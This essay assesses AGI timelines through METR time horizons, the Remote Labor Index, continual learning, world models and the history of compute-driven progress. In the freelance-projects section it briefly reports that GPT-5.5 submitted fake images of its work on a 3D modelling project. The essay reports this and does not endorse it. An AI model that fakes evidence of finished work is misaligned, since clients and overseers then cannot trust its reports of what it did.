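The larger part was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America credits it with the gains in coding and mathematics. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, describes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* a supply chain of companies that create practice environments where AI models learn to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Models have therefore learned to do much of what AutoGPT's script did for them.

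Scripts still matter. METR, for example, runs each model inside a "scaffold" that gives it tools and manages its loop of actions. But training takes far more compute and expert labour than writing a script, so it favours large companies. The 2023 researchers had warned that progress in large models might overtake their approach. They also expected that agents would soon learn continuously and choose what to learn, which remains unsettled. In late 2024 some still thought this ability was fairly easy to reach and expected AGI with it within five years.

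### Coding agents as a test

Coding should be one of the best cases for the incentive argument. Programmers are expensive, the code they write is already text, and a computer can test a program by running it. Customers have paid OpenAI and Anthropic, but the companies' combined revenue doesn't show how much came from coding agents. Revenue also doesn't measure how much of a job the agents finish, which requires separate tests.

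The best known is METR's time horizon, which covers mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of people's successful times. METR then fits a curve for each model, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task of length t, h is its 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

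In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) calls 27 hours about a working week, but it is closer to three and a half working days. At the reported rate, horizons grow roughly tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold when they doubled every seven months. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028.

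However, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some early growth in horizons was less impressive than it looked, but this can't explain the recent growth, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes by early 2025.

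The human completion times are another source of error. METR leaves out people's failed attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

A customer may care more about reliability than about task length. If β were 0.86, a value chosen only for illustration, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5.4 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of less than eight minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks and the results would depend heavily on the method.

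People also make mistakes, but they complete long jobs by catching their own errors. An agent can do the same if it has a way to detect failure. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success and a perfect check identified the successes, an agent would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. In practice, the attempts are far from independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could have raised its success rate to about two-thirds at most, and the remaining tasks needed a better model.

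METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day's work. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and the people it times are more like new hires than experienced staff because they have little background knowledge. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Agents scored substantially lower when its researchers judged the overall quality of the work instead of relying on automatic tests.

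In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. He extrapolates that the best models would have a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate at the start of September 2026. That is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI's internal work, which is about 12 minutes, and 177 times the estimate for Google's, which is about 9 minutes.

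Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation. Naam derives the 26.7 hours from an index of many benchmarks, whereas METR's 27 hours is a measurement at 50% success. With the illustrative curve above, METR's figure would fall to 5.4 hours at 80%, and the gaps would shrink to about 27 and 36 times. Impossible requests matter too, because no model can reach 80%, however short the task, if more than a fifth of what staff ask for can't be done or is too badly described to attempt. Even so, a gap this large suggests that METR's horizons greatly overstate how much ordinary research work a company can hand over to models.

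### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing whether customers would accept finished work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and the mean was 28.9 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the complete product. Human reviewers then compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's score is the share of projects that pass.

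| Date | Best agent | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, which the company ran at a high effort setting. The same announcement reported scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The July figure covers only 218 projects because US export controls interrupted the test. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, it would still have scored 14.6%.

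Part of the rise by July came from a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots, compared them with the brief and reported faults to the first agent, until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety thinks this loop turned extra spending into better work. The loop also closely resembles the executive function that the 2023 researchers wanted to add. But new models arrived at the same time, so the scores don't isolate the loop's contribution.

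The rise matters commercially because it may bring the cost of an accepted project below what the average freelancer charged. The 240 projects were worth a little over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on an attempt. If it spent the full amount every time, each accepted project cost about $930 at a success rate of 16.1%. At 41.3% and the same budget, each would cost about $360. This comparison is rough, because agents probably succeed more often at the cheaper projects and Anthropic may have allowed a different budget.

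The calculation also leaves out the cost of finding the failures. When the Center for AI Safety replaced human reviewers with AI ones, the AI reviewers overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its work, and a reviewer could detect this only by opening the 3D model. A client who has to inspect every delivery that closely faces Gwern's bottleneck again.

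The freelance projects also differ from METR's tasks in a way that makes extrapolation risky. In programming, work that takes people longer tends to be harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that this relationship did not hold across the index's wider range of fields. Work that satisfies a freelancer's client may also fall short of what an employer wants. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

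### Would customers prefer many services?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubts that market pressure would naturally produce one general agent. He has proposed that advanced AI could instead be many services, each doing a bounded job. A firm could buy one service to translate contracts and another to design circuits. Other services could develop new ones as customers needed them. Together they might cover every task a general agent could do, without any one system pursuing its own goals across all of them.

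Customers would have reasons to like a service with a narrow job. It is easier to test and price, and they know whom to blame when it fails. A small model built for one purpose may also be much cheaper to run than a large general one. People already buy most software for a narrow job.

Someone or something still has to choose the services, pass work between them and notice when the combined result is wrong. If a person does this, Amdahl's law applies again, and the customer will pay for a system that does the coordinating, which would be an agent that uses the services as tools. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* adds that turning a tool into an agent may be easy, since developers might turn even an AI built to know nothing about the world into a general agent by training it on real-world data. In a passage quoted there, Drexler himself writes that he assumes concerns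 about agents are important.

Researchers who take a middle position accept that firms will build agents, but think most of the intelligence will come from large models trained to predict fixed data, with a comparatively light layer on top that chooses actions. Today's products look much like this, with many separate tools for coding, research and customer service running on the same few general models.

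If Drexler is right, the result may therefore be a different form of AGI more than a different arrival date. A developer could sell a large bundle of services as one system and meet a definition of AGI based on the share of work it does, but not one that requires a single system that learns as people do. Under the stricter definition, Drexler's view does weaken the incentive argument, because customers would have less reason to pay for such a learner if the services were good enough.

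### Paying for one skill at a time

Patel objects that the way companies now improve their models is evidence that the models lack generality. People don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might use before they start a job. Patel argues that training models on Excel and web browsers in advance is pointless if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. He quotes Beren Millidge, who compares the billions spent on having doctors and PhDs write questions and example answers to earlier expert systems, in which programmers tried to write specialists' knowledge directly into software.

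Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel replies that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks of its own. Workers are valuable, he argues, because nobody has to build a training programme for each of these tasks.

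Market pressure fills the gaps in models' skills that many customers share, but leaves the rest until training becomes much cheaper or models learn by themselves. Suppose it costs $1 million to train a model to recognise cells on a certain kind of slide. A developer makes a profit if 10,000 laboratories each pay $200, but nobody will train the model for $200 if only one laboratory uses the method. Patel thinks most jobs contain too many of these small, local gaps for any fixed set of skills to automate them.

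But Patel's inference from companies' actions to their beliefs is weaker. A company that expects a breakthrough in five years still needs revenue this year and will lose customers to a rival if it waits. It can also be cheaper to teach a skill once, centrally, than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel concedes this for browsers and other common tools, but not for knowledge specific to one firm.

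A reader replying to Patel's post goes further, asking him to judge the whole collection of AI agents inside a company, not the single model. The agents could detect from customers' complaints that they lack a skill, build practice environments, train on them and update the model, with little human help. Even if they needed a thousand times as much experience as a person, 20,000 copies gathering it in parallel would learn the skill about twenty times as fast as that person. The reader admits that this fails where nobody can run thousands of attempts, as in learning to win a war. The approach would also struggle with the single laboratory's slides, unless the laboratory gave the agents an easy way to practise on its data.

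Patel also thinks incentives are strong. He expects AGI within a decade or two, and argues that companies would pay trillions of dollars a year for AI as capable as their staff. He takes the shortfall in revenue as a sign that AI isn't that capable yet. In December 2025 he put the shortfall at four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000. Todd reports $100 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic. Patel puts wages in the tens of trillions of dollars, and a figure of $30 trillion, for example, would be 300 times that revenue.

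### Wanting an ability and being able to build it

The weakest step in the incentive argument is the assumption that developers can build an ability because customers would pay for it. Drug companies have known for decades that a cure for Alzheimer's disease would make a fortune, but they still have no cure.

Coding agents are good evidence that the step can work quickly, but they succeed largely because code is easy to check. A developer can pay for practice problems, let a model attempt them millions of times, and have a computer mark the results. Newsroom America points out that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. METR's November tests included such work, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

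AI companies have strong reasons to want better judgement from their models. They would use it in their own research before selling it, and it would probably be worth more to them than additional code. Weak demand therefore can't explain why the models' judgement has lagged behind their coding.

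## Why do some researchers think a conceptual advance is still missing?

Some researchers think current methods lack something essential, such as learning that continues after a model goes on sale, an internal model of how the world works, or a learning method closer to the brain's. But AI companies may need only more time and training data to build models with better judgement.

These researchers disagree about how much would have to change. Demis Hassabis thinks AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs on top of today's systems. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, holds a similar position. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he agreed with Patel that LLMs' inability to keep learning is a major bottleneck. Yann LeCun and Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how the brain learns, think LLMs are the wrong foundation.

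### What 76% of researchers doubted

In the Association for the Advancement of AI's survey of March 2025, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The question left out current approaches with something new added, so the result doesn't distinguish respondents who think LLMs need an addition from those who think LLMs must be replaced. Someone who expected AGI in 2029 from an LLM with one new way of storing what it learns should have answered "unlikely", and so should someone who expected researchers to abandon LLMs and reach AGI in 2080.

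It was also unclear what counted as a current approach. Models that reason at length before answering had been on sale for less than a year, and companies have since trained them with far more reinforcement learning. A respondent could have counted that extra training as scaling or as a new method. The result is good evidence that most of these researchers did not expect larger versions of the 2025 models to be enough, but weak evidence about how long they expected to wait.

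### Learning on the job

People get better at a job by doing it, but when a company releases an LLM for sale, it freezes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model can still use whatever is in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take into account at once, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that deployed models learn "essentially nothing". If conditions change, the model can't adapt by itself, so engineers have to gather new data and build a new one. Dupoux and his colleagues argue that more training data can't fix this, because real life keeps changing and producing rare cases.

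Dupoux and colleagues want to combine two ways of learning that AI researchers mostly study separately. System A learns by observing, as babies learn the sounds of their native language before they can speak it. System B learns by acting, as toddlers learn to walk. Observation works well with huge datasets but struggles to separate causes from correlations, while learning by action takes an enormous number of attempts. A controller, System M, would select when to use each and what to learn from, choices that engineers now make by hand. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an effective way to build such a system at scale. They suggest a slow outer process, modelled on evolution, that would adjust the controller and the starting state of the other two systems together.

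Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that longer context windows and better notes can't replace learning that changes a model's weights, though some people at AI companies hope they will be enough. Suppose a network teaches itself an Atari game over a million steps, and an LLM-like model learns to predict its moves. The model's weights are then frozen. To keep improving as the network did, the model would have to reproduce the effect of a million changes to the network's weights without changing its own. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where a million steps of learning lead is to run them.

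Byrnes also imagines an LLM trained on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that the books don't answer, or extend the subject. An LLM produces each word, or part of a word, with one pass through a fixed stack of layers, and within a pass information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If the chain of new concepts is too long for the layers to work through, the model fails to understand the page. Its weights are the same on the next pass, whereas a student's brain would change as she read, though she might need months to learn the subject.

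A critic replies that the model can write as it reads. If it ended one stretch of reasoning with a plain explanation of matrices, later passes could start from that explanation, so the number of layers would no longer limit the number of steps. Reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations that suit its own layers. Byrnes answers that the textbooks already contain plain explanations, and that the model's notes only make the textbook longer. That answer seems too quick, because people wrote the textbooks for other people, and nobody knows how much better an explanation could be if a model learned to write it for itself. The critic concedes that current models are bad at this. Nobody has run the experiment, which would require training a large model from scratch on filtered text.

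More importantly for the date, the same critic argues that automating AI research may not require learning as deep as reinventing linear algebra, because LLMs already know the relevant mathematics and engineering from training. Much ordinary work is similar. An assistant that joins a law firm doesn't have to invent a new branch of law, but it does have to learn the clients' preferences, and better notes might be enough for that. *When Memories Get Good* (2026) predicts that ordinary progress in memory and long contexts will make a prosaic kind of continual learning "quite useful" over 2026 and 2027. Earlier models tended to bring up stored notes where they weren't relevant. In one test, Claude ignored an irrelevant note about an apple, while Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, always mentioned it.

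Researchers are also looking for quick ways to change the weights themselves. In February 2026 the company Sakana published a method in which a second network reads a document and immediately generates a small set of weight changes for an LLM, without the usual training. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, by which he means learning that can build on itself for decades, as a person's learning does between ages 15 and 35. Simpler weight updates often damage abilities a model already has, so the leading companies have not widely adopted them.

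"Continual learning" therefore covers abilities that could arrive many years apart. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems", and reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution in 2026. Both could be right about a model that learns a firm's habits but wrong about one that founds a new science. Byrnes's standard is more demanding than almost any work-based definition of AGI. He imagines sealing a data centre full of AI systems for the equivalent of 100 years, with no new information from outside, and then checking whether they have developed new fields of science.

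### A learning method like the brain's

Byrnes expects real continual learning to come from a different kind of AI, and his main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. As he describes it, the cortex has about 100 million repeating units, begins in a more or less random state and uses roughly the same learning algorithm throughout. The design has to be simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify. Yet it let people invent farming, computers and rockets, which had little to do with life on the African savannah. So a compact learning method that reaches general intelligence exists, but neuroscientists still don't know how it works.

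He contrasts this with the way developers add skills to LLMs. A person operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better within hours, and nobody has to collect a dataset or build a simulator first. His argument is close to Patel's complaint about paying for one skill at a time, and he cites the brain as proof that another way is possible.

But the cortex doesn't prove that AGI needs such a method, any more than birds proved that flying machines must flap their wings. When Byrnes set out this view, he said he believed that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, but he didn't argue for it. His argument about continual learning gives that belief some support, although he warns readers not to conclude from it that LLMs can't reach superintelligence.

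Critics doubt that LLMs are so unlike the brain. Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes in arguing against skill-by-skill training, has written that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. Several alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most LLMs, perform about as well as it does but no better. This may mean that scale matters more than design, or equally that all these designs share a limitation.

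Byrnes guesses that a single consumer gaming chip could train a human-level AI from scratch, with about a thousandth of the compute developers were using to train LLMs in 2022. One objection is that the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take about 3,000 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte gaming card. His guess therefore holds only if a human-level AI can do without equivalents of most of those connections. If he is right, the date of AGI depends little on who can afford a data centre.

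One objection is that if such a valuable method exists, we might expect somebody to have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that people have rarely taken many years to make a hugely profitable breakthrough once it was possible, though he lists a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize, and doubted that even billions would necessarily have produced a proof. AI systems that cost many billions to develop have since helped produce one. The long wait still supports his point that a reward can't determine when a discovery is made, but the proof is also evidence that money spent for other reasons can help lead to one.

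In 2025 Byrnes tended to put brain-like AGI "probably 5 to 25 years" away. One reader concluded instead, from the same premises, that if LLMs stall, there is no particular reason to expect a much better successor within ten years, because neuroscientists have been looking for the brain's algorithm for a long time. Another reader pointed out that experiments are getting cheaper. A training run with about as much compute as a brain uses in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000 and should cost about $30,000 five years later. Even that reader thought falling costs and similar reasons alone didn't justify more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years.

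### Predicting the world instead of text

LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that LLMs do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He pointed out that teenagers learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere. He left Meta to work on an alternative to LLMs, and his new company's first funding round reportedly raised $1 billion (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026), so investors are evidently willing to fund a different approach as well as larger LLMs.

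The alternative is a world model, a system that predicts how a situation will change and what an action would do to it. LeCun proposed a way to train one in 2022, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). Suppose x is what a car's camera sees now, a is a turn of the steering wheel, and y is what the camera sees a second later. A model that predicted y pixel by pixel would waste effort on every leaf beside the road. JEPA instead uses an encoder E to turn each scene into a much shorter list of numbers, and a predictor P to forecast the second list from the first. In simplified form, training minimises

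‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The encoder can drop unpredictable details, such as the movement of leaves, and keep the road and the other cars. It could also give every scene the same list, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) explains that developers prevent this by adding a training term that rewards more informative lists. To plan, the system tries many sequences of actions in the predictor and chooses one that leads close to the goal.

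Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, replies that LLMs are already world models of a restricted kind. The state is the text so far, and the only action is to add a token, which is a word or part of one. Almost any text generator meets that definition, so it does little to settle the dispute. Dubois's better evidence comes from OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity with more than 99% accuracy, which shows that a model that predicts text can keep track of something the text never describes.

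But Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, so it is the sort of predictable sequence that LeCun already concedes. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a harder test, in which researchers combined LLaMA-33B, a fairly small LLM, with a planning algorithm that used it to predict the results of actions. The combination produced better plans than GPT-4 did by reasoning step by step. But the survey also notes that text loses fine spatial detail, continuous motion and exact measurements.

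LeCun's case is therefore much stronger for physical work than for office work. If he is right, the missing advance could delay high-level machine intelligence, which includes driving and surgery, without delaying AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it. At least one of his predictions about the limits of GPT models has also failed, which is some reason to be cautious about his view.

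Dubois thinks developers can get from LLMs to JEPA in small steps. A model can learn to predict several tokens at once, then a summary of what comes later, then its own next internal state, all from ordinary internet text. Only the final step after these requires records of what a system observed, what it did and what happened next. Dubois counts about a billion such samples, compared with ten trillion tokens of text. Part of what LeCun calls a missing idea may therefore be missing data, which companies can pay to collect by deploying more robots and sensors. Dubois agrees with LeCun that current LLMs can't plan by predicting the results of actions in this way, and suspects that doing so will require a new design for continuous data, as important as the transformer was for text.

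### How much do impressive results prove?

Another alignment researcher, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, doesn't claim to know which ideas are missing, but he argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023) that people infer too much from what LLMs can do. When a person talks fluently about an advanced branch of mathematics, listeners can safely assume that she has a feel for it and could apply it somewhere new. The same inference fails for LLMs because developers train them on short, easily scored tasks with many examples, and observers judge them on the same kind of task.

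He also thinks that when a machine surprises observers by succeeding at a task, they conclude that it is more intelligent than they expected, but they should also conclude that the task needs less general intelligence than they thought. For example, a search engine can display a superb poem in a second, but nobody who knows how it works takes that as evidence of poetic talent.

Benson-Tilsen makes a related argument in response to people who say AGI needs only memory, self-play, or continual learning, which is that a working example of an idea is rarely its most powerful form. AlphaZero became superhuman at board games by playing against itself, but children's play and natural selection involve far richer kinds of self-play that nobody has reproduced. By the same reasoning, a product that keeps notes between conversations doesn't show that anyone has solved continual learning.

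His view risks being unfalsifiable, because he could treat any success as proof that the task was easy. When pressed in 2025, he named three achievements that would count against it: producing many new concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, doing insightful science without help, and matching the abilities of current LLMs with 300 times less training data. In 2023 he had said he would be fairly impressed if an LLM could tell valid proofs from invalid ones in general. Systems that help to prove the Riemann hypothesis have surely met that standard. It may take years to judge whether they have also produced concepts that mathematicians will keep using.

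Benson-Tilsen once proposed a test much like Byrnes's, with angular momentum in place of linear algebra. In 2025 he called his example confused, because so many other ideas developed alongside angular momentum that it is unclear what a developer should delete. He also said he wouldn't be very surprised if a future model passed. Byrnes's version may have the same weakness.

Perhaps the best reply came from one of Benson-Tilsen's readers, who argued that a system that learns from far more data than a person needs could still reach the same abilities if developers can afford the data, and that past progress has taken fewer new ideas than many people predicted. Benson-Tilsen answered that brute force extends the range of tasks a little at a time but doesn't help much with long, ill-defined ones. The time horizons METR measures have since reached 27 hours. That is more than a small extension,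 but it came on the kind of checkable task where he already expected progress.

### Does a missing idea mean a late date?

Sarma and colleagues associate later dates for AGI with needing a radical departure from today's methods rather than a few targeted innovations. The researchers' own estimates fit that pattern poorly.

| Researcher | What is missing | How much would change | Own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
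| Hassabis | One or two breakthroughs | Additions to today's systems | 5 to 10 years (2025) |
| LeCun | World models | The foundation | "Several years if not a decade", perhaps much longer (2024) |
| Byrnes | Brain-like learning | The foundation | Probably 5 to 25 years (2025) |
| Benson-Tilsen | An unknown number of ideas | Unknown | Median about 2075 (2023) |

LeCun and Byrnes want the most radical change and still allow for early dates, probably because each thinks he knows roughly where to look. The number of discoveries that have to follow one another may matter more than how radical each one is. Benson-Tilsen suggests modelling the wait with Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for k events to happen if they arrive at random at an average rate λ:

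P(all k by time t) = 1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

Suppose such discoveries come once a decade on average, a rate invented for illustration. If AGI needs one, there is a 39% chance of having it within five years, and the median wait is 7 years. If it needs two, the chance falls to 9% and the median wait rises to 17 years. If it needs five, the chance is about 1 in 6,000 and the median wait is 47 years. Needing two discoveries instead of one therefore moves the median date from the early 2030s to the 2040s.

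In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that "AGI is far away" does not follow from "LLMs aren't enough." He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted t years has an even chance of lasting another t, and a t/(t + s) chance of lasting at least s more. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years, since 9/(9 + 3) is 75%. By the same rule, an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years.

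The result depends heavily on how far back AGI's lineage splits from that of LLMs. If AGI needs an advance as basic as the multi-layer neural network, which Alexander dates to 1967, the rule gives a 25% chance of one within 20 years and a 50% chance within 59. Alexander thinks AGI will probably use deep learning because the brain is itself a neural network. Byrnes seems to agree in part, since he expects real continual learning to run on ordinary deep-learning software. Counting from 2010 instead gives a median of 2042, which is within Byrnes's own range. But the rule estimates when the next advance of a given size will arrive, and that advance might not be the one AGI needs.

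Alexander also argues that developers would adopt a new method quickly because they already have the computing power to scale it up. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. But faster scaling shortens only the wait after a discovery. If someone finds the missing method in 2045, scaling it in one year instead of five brings AGI forward from 2050 to 2046.

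The point hardly matters for Byrnes, because he already expects the new method to need very little compute. It also helps LeCun's programme less than it appears to, because robots and cars have not yet recorded enough data on the results of their actions. A very different method might also run poorly on today's chips.

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten also predicts that AI companies won't risk pursuing new methods while scaling still works. If it stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, after which progress resumes at the old rate. One of his readers agrees that the full search won't start until scaling stops working, and adds that companies have little reason to scale up continual learning while they keep training new models. If so, profits from LLMs could delay the discovery that sceptics think is missing. Alexander's estimate of a few months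 also depends on one of the existing proposals working, which Byrnes doubts. And if Byrnes is right about compute, a new method would break from the old trend, because companies could immediately run it in data centres far larger than it needs.

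## How much of past progress came from spending and how much from ideas?

Some past advances in AI came only after someone had the idea, then spread quickly because the computing power already existed. In other cases, the technology came late or never came, despite years of funding and eager customers.

### Five cases

In 1965, Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford began work, largely with public money, on the best-known early expert system, which applied rules drawn from specialists. The idea became commercially useful about 15 years later, when the Digital Equipment Corporation started using a system called XCON to check the components of customers' computer orders. The company reported savings of tens of millions of dollars a year, and other firms then wanted expert systems too. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, spent about $1 billion on a machine intelligence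 programme between 1983 and 1993, and Japan's government funded a rival one. However, the rules were expensive to maintain and failed on unforeseen cases, and in 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of these systems collapsed. Demand had produced some useful products but no general reasoner, though 1980s computers were so slow that a better idea might have failed on them too.

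Deep learning's breakthrough in 2012 had very little commercial backing. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a neural network called AlexNet on two graphics chips made for video games. It had an error rate of about 15% in a contest to label photographs, against 26% for the runner-up. Public research money supported the academics, and gamers had in effect paid for the chips. Yann LeCun and his colleagues had trained a network of similar design to read handwritten digits in 1989. AlexNet was new mostly because it combined that design with fast chips, a very large set of labelled photographs and some better training techniques. The techniques mattered too. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network at its original size, trained it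 with modern techniques and cut its error rate by 60%.

Google paid for most of the work on the transformer, which its researchers published in 2017 as a better way to translate text. They had dropped the step-by-step processing of earlier language networks and relied on attention, which lets a network weigh every word in a passage against the others. Other researchers had introduced attention about three years before. The transformer experiments took little computing power. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, calculates that all the training runs in the paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100, a chip that AI companies bought in huge numbers from 2023, could do that in about 11 hours at its full rated speed. The largest training runs now exceed 10^26 operations, according to the *International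 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), or about 2.5 million times as many. The transformer was useful almost at once, and Google was using it in its search engine by 2019.

Of the five cases, reasoning models give the most support to people who stress commercial incentives. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024, after using reinforcement learning to train it to write out long chains of reasoning before it answered. Researchers had known since 2022 that models do better when asked to work step by step, so the idea took about two years to become a product. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model within months. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that o1's likely predecessor would have needed about nine times as much compute in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, to match o1 on graduate-level science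 questions. The reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the compute. Similar estimates for Anthropic's models centre on ten times, with about half the gain coming from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. These figures are rough and come mostly from tests with checkable answers. On about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined, reasoning brought essentially no improvement.

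Self-driving cars had more eager customers than any of these. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless car that could cross a stretch of desert, and no entrant got further than eight miles. A year later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Google started its own project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a driverless service to the public eight years later, and only in the suburbs of Phoenix. It has since expanded to several other American cities. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its robotaxi business before giving up in 2024. No single invention separates the cars of 2005 from those that now carry passengers, so the delay isn't clear evidence of a missing idea either. The engineers had to deal with an enormous number of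 rare situations, which took far longer than their funders had expected.

The two technologies with the most impatient customers fell short of expectations, while the two ideas that mattered most to today's models cost very little to find. But these are famous cases, and people forget the cheap ideas that led nowhere, so researchers need another way to measure how much progress came from spending and how much from ideas.

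### The arithmetic of effective compute

Most estimates start from effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. METR defines the growth in effective compute between an older model and a newer one as the factor by which the older model's developers would have had to increase their compute to match the newer model without new methods. METR assumes they would have had about three months to adapt to the extra compute.

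Suppose that compute grows fourfold a year and that better methods make each unit of it three times as productive. Effective compute then grows twelvefold. Since the two factors multiply, researchers divide the credit with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

ln 4 / ln 12 = 1.39 / 2.48 ≈ 0.56

Compute accounts for 56% of the growth and better methods for 44%.

Only part of the 56% comes from spending, because a dollar buys more computing each year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), a paper from Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of training a leading model rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016. At that rate, spending would account for 35% of the growth in the example (ln 2.4 / ln 12), and the remaining 21% would come from getting more computing for each dollar. Chip companies needed both ideas and investment to make that possible, so the 21% can't be credited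 neatly to either spending or ideas.

### What Ho and colleagues found

Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the efficiency term. They gathered published results for more than 400 language models, ran 25 evaluations of their own, and ended up with 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they had enough information. Each had a score for how well it predicted text from Wikipedia or from a standard collection of English. They then fitted a formula that, slightly simplified, is

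L = A / (N·e^(gt))^α + B / (D·e^(ht))^β

L is the model's error, N is its number of weights, D is the amount of training text and t is the time in years. A, B, α and β are constants. Better methods reduce the number of weights and the amount of training text needed to reach a given error, at rates g and h respectively. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so better methods raise effective compute at the rate g + h.

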